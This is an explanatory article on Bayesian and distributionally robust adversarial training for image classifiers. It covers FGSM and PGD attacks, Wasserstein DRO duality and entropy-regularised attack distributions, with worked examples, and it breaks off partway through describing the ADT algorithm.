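# Bayesian adversarial learning: modelling uncertainty about attacks to defend against unseen adversaries

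## Attacks, robust training and Bayesian inference: the background

Bayesian adversarial learning is a family of methods for making machine-learning models withstand deliberately altered inputs. Most robust training uses the single most harmful version of each training example that an attack algorithm can find within a fixed limit. Bayesian methods instead treat the attack, or the process that produces attacks, as unknown, give it a probability distribution, and average over that distribution when training or predicting. The approach draws on research into attacks on neural networks, which began around 2013, and on the much older field of Bayesian statistics.

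### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the answer from GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection, changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

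Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the score rises by about 10.5, although no single value changes visibly. On this account, deep networks are close enough to linear over short distances for the same attack to work.

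### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only relative to a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they can change, and by how much. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, makes the usual distinction between white-box attackers, who have full access to the model's internals, and black-box attackers, who typically interact only with its outputs. Black-box attacks can still succeed because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different architecture or training set.

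The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change that the threat model allows, measured by a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is its largest single component in absolute value, $\max_j |\delta_j|$, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 before rescaling, so the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows each value to change by at most 8 levels.

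Each of these two budgets allows perturbations that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255, as the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. An attacker with the $\ell_2$ budget can instead change a single value by about 127 levels, sixteen times what the $\ell_\infty$ budget permits. Both budgets only approximate the requirement that the picture still look the same. For example, a slight rotation can exceed either budget without changing anything that matters to a viewer.

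### Robust training and the attacks inside it

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training puts an attack inside the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the form that most later work has adopted. For $n$ training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a model $f_\theta$, it reads

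$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If some $\theta$ brought the expression close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model on those examples. This guarantee covers only the perturbations included in the maximisation. It also requires finding the true maximum, which practical attacks on deep networks only approximate.

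The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value, and the attack moves each value by the full budget in that direction. For logistic regression, this is the worst perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ budget. In a deep network, the gradient can change along the way, so the initial direction may no longer raise the loss by the end of a long step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed to be fast rather than optimal.

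Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the long step with several short ones:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta^0$ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current altered image and move every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
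3. Apply the projection $\Pi$, which returns the perturbation to the budget. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm this means cutting back any component larger than $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. For a stronger attack, restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. With these settings, if a pixel value starts 3 levels above its original and its gradient stays positive, it rises to 5, then 7, then 9 levels above, and the projection cuts it back to 8. If the gradient's sign flips because other pixels have changed, the value moves back down.

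During training, the algorithm runs PGD on each small batch of images, replaces the images with the altered versions, and takes one gradient step on $\theta$ as if the perturbations were fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies treating them as fixed under certain regularity conditions, provided that the attack has reached the true maximum. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

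To test how well PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that a model robust to PGD would resist every attack that relies on gradients alone. However, the perturbations PGD found were about as far apart as random points within the allowed budget. A single image therefore has many distinct attacks of nearly equal strength, and the starting point determines which one a PGD run returns. Repeated passes through the training data supply some variety, but the training objective contains no term for it.

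### What current models achieve

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. The leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning, and lists a lower figure if a stronger evaluation has found one. In April 2026 the highest robust accuracy listed for CIFAR-10 at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 was 73.71%, for a model by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. A normally trained network on the same leaderboard scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under attack.

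Two papers report higher numbers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for MeanSparse, a variant that adds an extra operation to the model of Bartoldson and colleagues. That is its AutoAttack score; RobustBench lists 73.10% as the best known value, based on a stronger attack that works around the added operation. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 74.97% from its own AutoAttack evaluation, but its model was not on the April leaderboard. About 74% is a fair reference point for other results at this budget.

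Much of the rise since 2017 came from scale. The leading model trained on 300 million synthetic images, so an older method may have scored lower because the idea behind it was worse or because it used less data. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. In a small study, they estimated that people also reach only about 90% on attacked images, because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture shows. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points.

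### Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before the data arrive. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is one produces the posterior, the distribution of the unknown after conditioning on the data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

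Suppose an operator faces one of two attackers. The skilled one fools the classifier with 80% of altered images, the crude one with 20%. Based on past experience, the operator assigns a prior probability of 0.3 to the skilled attacker and 0.7 to the crude one. Two altered images arrive, and both fool the classifier. If each attacker's attempts are independent, the likelihood is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for the skilled attacker and $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for the crude one. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.192 and 0.028. Dividing each by their sum, 0.220, gives posterior probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13.

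The predictive distribution is the forecast for the next observation, averaged over the posterior. Here the chance that a third altered image succeeds is $0.87 \times 0.8 + 0.13 \times 0.2$, or about 0.72. An operator who considered only the most likely attacker would estimate 0.80. The gap is small after two images and would shrink with more evidence of the same kind. When there is little evidence, or when the possible attackers call for different defences, the gap can change what the operator should do.

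The same scheme applies to the weights of a neural network. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights, and its predictions average over that posterior. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) found such networks highly susceptible to simple attacks, so averaging does not by itself make them safe. The practical difficulty is the denominator $p(D)$, a sum or integral over every possible value of $\theta$. With two attackers it has two terms, but for a network's weights no one can calculate it exactly, so users rely on one of two kinds of approximation.

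Markov chain Monte Carlo replaces the exact posterior with a long series of random draws. Each draw depends only on the one before, and the rule for moving between them ensures that, in the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Averages over the draws then stand in for the integrals. Gibbs sampling does this for several unknowns by taking them in turn: draw the first from its distribution given the current values of the others, then the second given the updated first, and so on round the cycle. It suits problems in which each of these conditional distributions is easier to handle than all the unknowns together. Langevin dynamics moves all components of $\theta$ at once, with a gradient step plus random noise:

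$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\theta \log p(\theta_t \mid D) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The term $p(D)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient. The noise $\xi_t$ keeps the chain exploring instead of settling at a single peak. A finite step size $\eta$ leaves some error unless the user adds a correction. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a related method that gives the moving point momentum, is the usual reference standard for Bayesian neural networks, but Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters.

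Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The user picks a manageable family of distributions $q(\theta)$, for instance independent Gaussians with adjustable means and widths, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D))$, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. The posterior is unknown, but minimising that divergence is equivalent to maximising

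$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\big),$$

which contains only the likelihood and the prior. The first term rewards values of $\theta$ that explain the data, and the second penalises straying from the prior. The method scales to large networks, at the cost of an error that more computing time need not remove: a family of single-peaked distributions cannot reproduce a posterior with several peaks, and this form of the divergence tends to favore a close fit to one of them.

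### From one attack to a distribution

Both kinds of approximation apply to attacks as well as to weights. An attack distribution $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ assigns probabilities to the altered inputs $x'$ that may replace a clean input $x$, and in the simplest version of the idea it takes the place of the maximum in the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_i, \theta)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

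Adversarial training is the special case in which the attack distribution puts all its probability on the worst perturbation. Spreading the probability without regard to how harmful the perturbations are achieves little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with uniform random noise inside the budget, which is also an average over a distribution of perturbations. It misclassified 90.4% of fast-gradient-sign examples, against 89.4% for a network without any such training and 17.9% for one trained on the attack itself. Random changes mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, while an attacker's changes all push the sum in the same direction. A useful attack distribution therefore has to put much of its weight on harmful inputs, and the methods differ chiefly in whether they derive that distribution from an optimisation, a posterior, or beliefs about the attacker.

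The other question is whether such a distribution protects a model against attacks outside the limits assumed in training. An "unseen" attack may be a different algorithm working within the same budget, or it may use a larger budget, another norm, or a kind of change that no norm describes well. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, limited their claim to different algorithms under the same threat model. Their attack distributions lie within the $\ell_\infty$ budget, so the attack that moves a single pixel value by 127 levels has probability zero under all of them. Any protection this kind of training gives against that attack must come from how the network generalises.

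## What a point estimate of the adversary is

In statistics, a point estimate is a single value given for an unknown quantity, without a measure of its uncertainty. In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, Ye and Zhu (2018) argued that existing defences minimise a "point estimate" of the worst-case loss and so ignore attackers who exceed the limits assumed in training. Their criticism covered both adversarial training, which looks for the worst altered version of each example, and distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the worst data distribution near the observed one.

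"Point estimate" is a loose term here, because both methods compute a maximum over a set of attacks rather than estimate what an attacker will probably do. The result is good if nothing in the set exceeds it, whereas an estimate would have to be close to the truth. Much of the dispute over point estimates comes from this difference.

### The worst input and the worst data distribution

The loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an altered input $x'$ with correct label $y_i$ is $L_i(x') = L(f_\theta(x'), y_i)$. In adversarial training, the point estimate for image $i$ is the altered input within the budget that maximises $L_i$. This input changes with $\theta$, but at each step the objective contains only one altered input per image.

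Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, starts from a more general worry: the data a model meets in use may come from a different distribution than the training data did. The trainer specifies a set of distributions, known as the ambiguity set, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used this idea as a defence against adversarial examples. If $\hat P$ is the distribution that gives probability $1/n$ to each training example, their starting point is

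$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\; W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x'),y)\big].$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\hat P$ is finite only for distributions that put all their probability on the training examples, so a worst distribution chosen by that measure could reweight the images but not alter them. The Wasserstein distance $W_c$ allows alterations because it treats $Q$ as the result of moving probability from the training examples to new places, at a cost $c(x', x)$ per unit of probability. The distance is the minimum total cost of doing so. Suppose there are two images, each with probability 1/2, and the cost is the squared distance. Moving one image by a length of 1 and the other not at all has a total cost of 1/2, and so does moving both by about 0.71. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the attacker alters only the images.

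### How the worst distribution reduces to single attacks

Maximising over every distribution near $\hat P$ looks like a much richer problem than finding one bad version of each image. A duality theorem shows that the difference is small. Sinha and colleagues replaced the fixed limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ for each unit of transport, which gives

$$\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L] - \gamma W_c(Q,\hat P)\Big\} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'}\Big\{L_i(x') - \gamma\, c(x',x_i)\Big\}.$$

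The derivation takes four steps.

1. $W_c$ is the cost of the cheapest transport plan. Subtracting $\gamma$ times the smallest cost gives the same result as taking the largest value of "loss minus $\gamma$ times cost" over all plans, so the attacker can choose $Q$ and the plan together.
2. Every plan starts from $\hat P$, which gives each example probability $1/n$. A plan therefore amounts to a distribution $q_i(x')$ for each example, which specifies where that example's probability goes. Since $Q$ is free, the attacker may pick any $q_i$.
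3. The quantity to maximise is now the average over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}_{q_i}[L_i(x') - \gamma c(x',x_i)]$. No term depends on another example's $q_i$, so the attacker can maximise them separately.
4. An average never exceeds the largest of the values that go into it. The attacker loses nothing by putting all of $q_i$ on a single maximiser.

Step 2 introduces an attack distribution for every example, and step 4 replaces each distribution with a single point. The worst distribution then puts probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ moved examples.

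For the original problem with a fixed budget $\rho$, the corresponding result is

$$\max_{W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L] = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'}\big\{L_i(x')-\gamma\, c(x',x_i)\big\}\Big\}.$$

The left side cannot exceed the right, because $\gamma(\rho - W_c)$ is never negative for a distribution within the budget, so adding it cannot lower the value. Equality is harder to prove. Sinha and colleagues prove it for continuous and convex costs, using the convexity of $W_c$ in $Q$ and the fact that $\hat P$ uses none of the budget. They credit Blanchet and Murthy with an earlier, more general proof.

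A linear loss makes the shift explicit. Let $L_i(x') = L_i(x_i) + g\cdot(x'-x_i)$, where $g$ is the gradient, and let the cost be squared distance. For a shift $\Delta = x'-x_i$, the attacker maximises $g\cdot\Delta - \gamma\|\Delta\|_2^2$. Setting the derivative $g - 2\gamma\Delta$ to zero gives

$$\Delta = \frac{g}{2\gamma}.$$

With $g = (3, 4)$ and $\gamma = 2.5$, the shift is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. It adds 5 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 2.5. Doubling $\gamma$ halves the shift. If the attacker has a fixed budget $\rho$ instead, the minimising $\gamma$ is $\|g\|_2/(2\sqrt{\rho})$ and every example moves a distance $\sqrt{\rho}$ along $g$. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\sqrt{\rho}$ would find the same perturbation.

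The rule of "one attack per example" has exceptions. If two altered inputs tie for the maximum, any mixture of them is equally bad, and a fixed budget can make such a mixture necessary. In an example adapted from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the only training point is 0, the attacker can move it anywhere between 0 and 2, and the loss is $\max(0, x'-1)$. The budget limits the average distance moved to 1. Moving the whole point to 1 uses the full budget and produces no loss. Moving half the probability to 2 and leaving the rest at 0 uses the same budget and produces an expected loss of 0.5, which is the maximum.

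Such splitting is rare in a large data set. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) proves that whenever a worst distribution exists, one exists with at most $n+1$ points. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means one altered version of each image, except for one image that may have two. A worst distribution may not exist. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives an example in which the attacker always gains by moving a smaller share of the probability further away. Pixel values are bounded, so this problem does not arise for images when the loss is continuous.

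Sinha and colleagues turned the duality result into a training procedure. For each sampled example, the algorithm takes 15 gradient steps to raise $L_i(x') - \gamma c(x',x_i)$ and then updates $\theta$ on the altered version. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the curvature of the cost outweighs that of the loss, so there is a single peak and gradient steps reliably find it. They showed that finding the worst perturbation in a box around an input is NP-hard in general for networks with ReLU units, which are not smooth, so they used a smooth alternative. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images at their main setting of $\gamma$. It failed for more than 10% when they halved $\gamma$ to prepare for a stronger attacker, so the algorithm could reliably find the true maximum mainly when the attacker was weak. Their models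 matched or beat other adversarially trained models against small perturbations but did worse against large ones, particularly under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

### Budgets shared between examples

The worst distribution can still differ from the set of worst inputs, because an attacker whose limit applies to the whole distribution can move one image less and another further. If the limit is on the $p$-Wasserstein distance, which is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distances moved, then $p = 2$ limits the root-mean-square distance and $p = \infty$ limits the largest distance. With $p = \infty$, the same limit applies to each image separately, and DRO becomes ordinary adversarial training. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) describes this connection as a duality between the two problems.

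*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that, for linear regression with squared error, the DRO objective equals an adversarial training objective with a budget $t_i$ that varies between examples. The worst squared error on example $i$ is $(|r_i| + t_i\|\beta\|_*)^2$, where the residual $r_i$ is the gap between prediction and answer, and $\|\beta\|_*$ measures the size of the regression weights. The attacker chooses the $t_i$ subject to a limit on their average $p$-th power.

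Suppose two examples have residuals 1 and 3, and $\|\beta\|_* = 1$. With a separate budget of 1 for each example, the worst squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. If only the average squared budget must stay at 1, the attacker can raise that average to 10.47 by perturbing the first example by 0.45 and the second by 1.34. Each example still receives a single perturbation, but the second is now larger than a per-example budget of 1 would allow.

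In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) applied the shared budget to CIFAR-10 classifiers with $p = 2$ and a radius of 8/255. Their attack stops changing an image once the model misclassifies it, which frees budget for images that are harder to attack. A fixed penalty $\gamma$ is optimal for some budget but not necessarily for the intended one, so they used a first-order approximation to the constrained problem instead. Fine-tuning robust networks this way improved their resistance to shared-budget attacks without reducing their resistance to ordinary ones, although the gains were smaller for networks pre-trained on tens of millions of synthetic images.

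DRO can thus prepare a model for some attacks that exceed the usual limit on individual images. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that DRO generalises better to unseen adversarial examples than pointwise training does, but they also found that it still overfits because it ignores sampling error. They add this error to the ambiguity set, which addresses uncertainty about the data but not about the attacker. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) describes a related limitation, which is that a discrete worst-case distribution contains only perturbed training points and can't be used to generate new bad cases elsewhere.

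### One attack, one process, several possible processes

A worst-case data distribution has many points because the data set has many examples. Their spread doesn't measure how many ways an attacker might alter any one example. Distinguishing three levels at which a model of the attacker can work helps keep these two kinds of variation separate.

A single attack is a function that returns one altered input $x' = a(x,\theta)$. An attack distribution $p(x' \mid x,\theta)$ describes one process whose output varies, such as PGD from a random starting point. A distribution over processes adds an unknown $\phi$, which stands for whatever the defender does not know about the attacker, such as the budget, the aim or the algorithm. Given $\phi$, each process has its own attack distribution $p(x' \mid x,\theta,\phi)$, and the defender assigns a probability $p(\phi)$ to each process. If one attacker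 alters $n$ inputs independently once $\phi$ is fixed, the joint distribution is

$$p(x'_1,\dots,x'_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_n,\theta) = \int p(\phi)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x'_i \mid x_i,\theta,\phi)\, d\phi.$$

Averaging over $\phi$ separately for each input would give an ordinary attack distribution, but it would ignore that all $n$ inputs face the same attacker.

Adversarial training uses a single attack per example, as does Wasserstein DRO, apart from the exceptions above. The adversarial distributional training of Dong and colleagues uses a distribution over attacks. Ye and Zhu claimed to place a distribution over the data-generating distribution, which would be a distribution over processes. However, a reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, noted that it defined only the distribution of the altered data given the model's parameters.

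Suppose an attacker has a budget of 1 with probability 0.8 or a budget of 3 with probability 0.2, and keeps the same budget for every input. An attack with budget 1 causes a loss of 0.5, and one with budget 3 causes a loss of 2.5. The expected loss per input is $0.8\times0.5 + 0.2\times2.5 = 0.9$. It would be the same if the attacker drew a new budget for every input, so the expected total over ten inputs is 9 in both cases.

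The chance that all ten inputs face budget 3 is 0.2 with one shared budget, but $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, with independent draws. If the operator can tolerate any total loss below 15, the shared attacker causes an intolerable loss with probability 0.2. Independent draws do so with probability 0.03, since at least five of the ten would have to be 3.

Standard training cannot detect this difference. Its objective is an average of expected losses, one per input, and each expectation is linear in the attack distribution. Taking the expectation over $\phi$ first therefore gives

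$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_i,\theta,\phi)}\big[L_i(x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \bar p(x'\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[L_i(x')\big], \qquad \bar p = \int p(\phi)\,p(x'\mid x_i,\theta,\phi)\,d\phi.$$

A trainer who minimises this average and never revises the model can replace the distribution over processes with the single mixture $\bar p$ without changing the best parameters. More elaborate modelling of the attacker helps only when the objective depends on several inputs jointly, as with a limit on total loss, or is nonlinear in some other way, as when the trainer wants a low expected loss under the worst of several processes.

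Modelling the budget as shared across inputs also helps when the defender can learn from observed attacks. Suppose the stronger attacker uses more than 1 unit of budget on only a random half of the inputs. After five altered inputs with perturbations of at most 1 unit, the probability of the stronger attacker falls from 0.2 to $0.2\times0.5^5/(0.2\times0.5^5+0.8)$, or about 0.008. One larger perturbation would raise it to 1. If budgets were independent across inputs, neither observation would help predict the next one. A defender who retrains between attacks, or adjusts predictions during an attack, therefore needs to represent what the attacks have in common.

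### The case against point estimates

The argument that Ye and Zhu made in outline has four premises:

1. Robust training prepares a model for one attack per example or for one data distribution.
2. Real attackers will often do something else.
3. A model prepared for one attack may fail against others.
4. Training on a distribution over attacks would take those others into account.

Premise 1 is accurate, apart from the occasional split example, and hardly anyone would dispute premise 2. Proponents of worst-case training have a good answer to premise 3. When the maximum loss is small, as Mądry and colleagues intended, it does not matter which attack in the set the attacker chooses, or how uncertain the defender is about that choice. The expected loss under any distribution over attacks in the set is also small, because it cannot exceed the maximum. On this view, worst-case training covers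 every attack in the set rather than ignoring all but the worst.

The coverage reply depends on finding the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated perturbations with a much higher loss. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model with an attack that alters all the test images jointly and pushes their distribution away from the original. A single run reduced accuracy to about 90.5% and 50 restarts reduced it to 88.7%, compared with 92.5% for a single run of PGD under the same budget. PGD had therefore missed successful attacks on some images. This is evidence of a weak search, and a stronger search may be enough to fix it. Despite its name, the distributional attack also produces one altered version of each image.

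Coverage is also less useful when the worst-case loss stays high. The best CIFAR-10 models still fail on about a quarter of images under attack, and for those images the worst-case loss provides little reassurance. Two models with equal worst-case losses may also perform very differently against the attacks used in practice. A worst-case objective scores these models equally, whereas an average over plausible attacks favors the one that performs better against them.

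The coverage reply does not apply to attacks outside the set. Ye and Zhu warned that robustness might "deteriorate sharply" against stronger attackers. Sinha and colleagues found a smooth decline on MNIST when the attacker had a larger budget than in training. Their duality result gives a reason to expect this, because for a fixed $\theta$ and $\gamma$ it bounds the worst-case loss at any budget $\rho$, and the bound rises by only $\gamma$ for each additional unit of $\rho$. However, they cautioned that their general bounds for unseen data may be too loose for security-critical use. MNIST is also an easy test, and a bound for one transport cost provides little information about an attack that the cost measures poorly, such as a small rotation.

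Premise 4 needs a qualification. A distribution confined to the original set adds no attacks to it, and a low expected loss is a weaker requirement than a low maximum loss. The distribution accounts for stronger attackers only if the trainer gives them positive probability, but a trainer who can name those attackers could also add them to the set and maximise the loss over the larger set. The two approaches differ in how much weight they give the stronger attackers. Suppose a trainer can choose among three models and again gives a budget of 3 a probability of 0.2.

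| Model | Loss at budget 1 | Loss at budget 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

Worst-case training with a budget of 1 selects A. With a budget of 3 it selects C, whose loss is triple B's against the likelier attacker and only slightly lower against the other. Averaging selects B, which has the lowest average loss for any probability of the stronger attacker between about 0.14 and 0.75, so the choice does not require a precise prior. It does require that the attacker's budget not depend on which model the trainer picks. An attacker who can always use a budget of 3 and wants to do the most damage will do so, and C is the right choice against that attacker.

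## Keeping an attack distribution from collapsing to one attack

A search for an attack distribution that favours harmful inputs ends at a single attack if it only maximises expected loss, for the same reason that the worst distribution in DRO consists of single moved examples. Dong and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed adversarial distributional training (ADT), and dealt with it by rewarding spread-out distributions.

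### The collapse and the entropy term

Let $L_i(\delta)$ be the loss on training image $i$ after a perturbation $\delta$, and let $S$ be the set of perturbations within the budget. ADT starts from the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{p_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L_i(\delta)\big],$$

where $p_i$ can be any distribution on $S$. Suppose that $S$ contained only three perturbations, with losses of 1, 2 and 3. Equal probabilities give an expected loss of 2. Dividing the probability between the two more harmful perturbations gives 2.5, and putting all of it on the worst gives 3. No distribution can beat 3, the largest of the losses being averaged. Ties aside, the inner maximisation therefore returns a point mass, and ADT reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

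Dong and colleagues added the entropy $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(\delta)]$, which is larger for more spread-out distributions, with a weight $\lambda > 0$. For a single image, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_p \; J(p), \qquad J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[L(\delta)\big] + \lambda H(p).$$

If $p$ can be any density on $S$, this problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(\delta) = \frac{\exp(L(\delta)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int_S \exp(L(\delta)/\lambda)\, d\delta.$$

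The proof takes three steps.

1. Take the logarithm of $p^*$ and rearrange to get $L(\delta) = \lambda\log p^*(\delta) + \lambda\log Z$.
2. Substitute this into $J$, which gives $J(p) = \lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(\delta) - \log p^*(\delta)]$.
3. The remaining expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. It is never negative and equals zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the maximiser and the maximum is $\lambda\log Z$.

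An increase of $\lambda$ in the loss multiplies the density by $e$, or about 2.7. For the three perturbations above, the corresponding probabilities are:

| $\lambda$ | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | over 0.9999 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 2.07 |

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the distribution collapses onto the worst perturbation again, and $\lambda\log Z$ approaches the maximum loss. As $\lambda$ grows, the distribution approaches uniform noise over the budget, which gave almost no protection when Goodfellow and colleagues trained on it.

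What counts as a small $\lambda$ depends on the number of pixels, because a real budget contains far more mild perturbations than harmful ones. Suppose that the loss on a CIFAR-10 image is linear, that all 3,072 values have gradients of the same size, and that the worst perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ budget raises the loss by 3. The density $p^*$ then treats the values independently, and the average rise is

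$$3\left(\coth\kappa - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{3}{3072\,\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the average rise is about 0.001, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it is about 0.1. Reaching half the maximum rise would take a $\lambda$ of about 0.0005. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real gradients are uneven and the density therefore puts more weight on the values that matter most. But a distribution can give harmful attacks exponentially more weight and still be almost indistinguishable from random noise.

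### How ADT fits the distribution

The integral $Z$ runs over thousands of dimensions, so ADT searches a manageable family of distributions instead of computing $p^*$. The explicit version of ADT uses a Gaussian and squeezes it into the budget:

$$\delta = \epsilon\tanh(u), \qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu,\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\big).$$

$\tanh$ maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation always stays within the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and one pixel value has $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. Its typical change is then about 6.1 levels, and draws one standard deviation below and above the mean give 3.7 and 7.2 levels.

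Each pixel value has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the draws are independent, so the distribution cannot represent correlations between pixels. If an image had two effective attacks that were exact opposites, a distribution wide enough to cover both would mostly produce mixtures, in which the changes partly cancel out. A narrow distribution around one of the two attacks would work better.

For each batch of images, the algorithm alternates between fitting the attack distributions and training the network:

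1. For each image, draw standard Gaussian noise $r$ and form the perturbation $\epsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r)$. Writing the draw this way makes the loss a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
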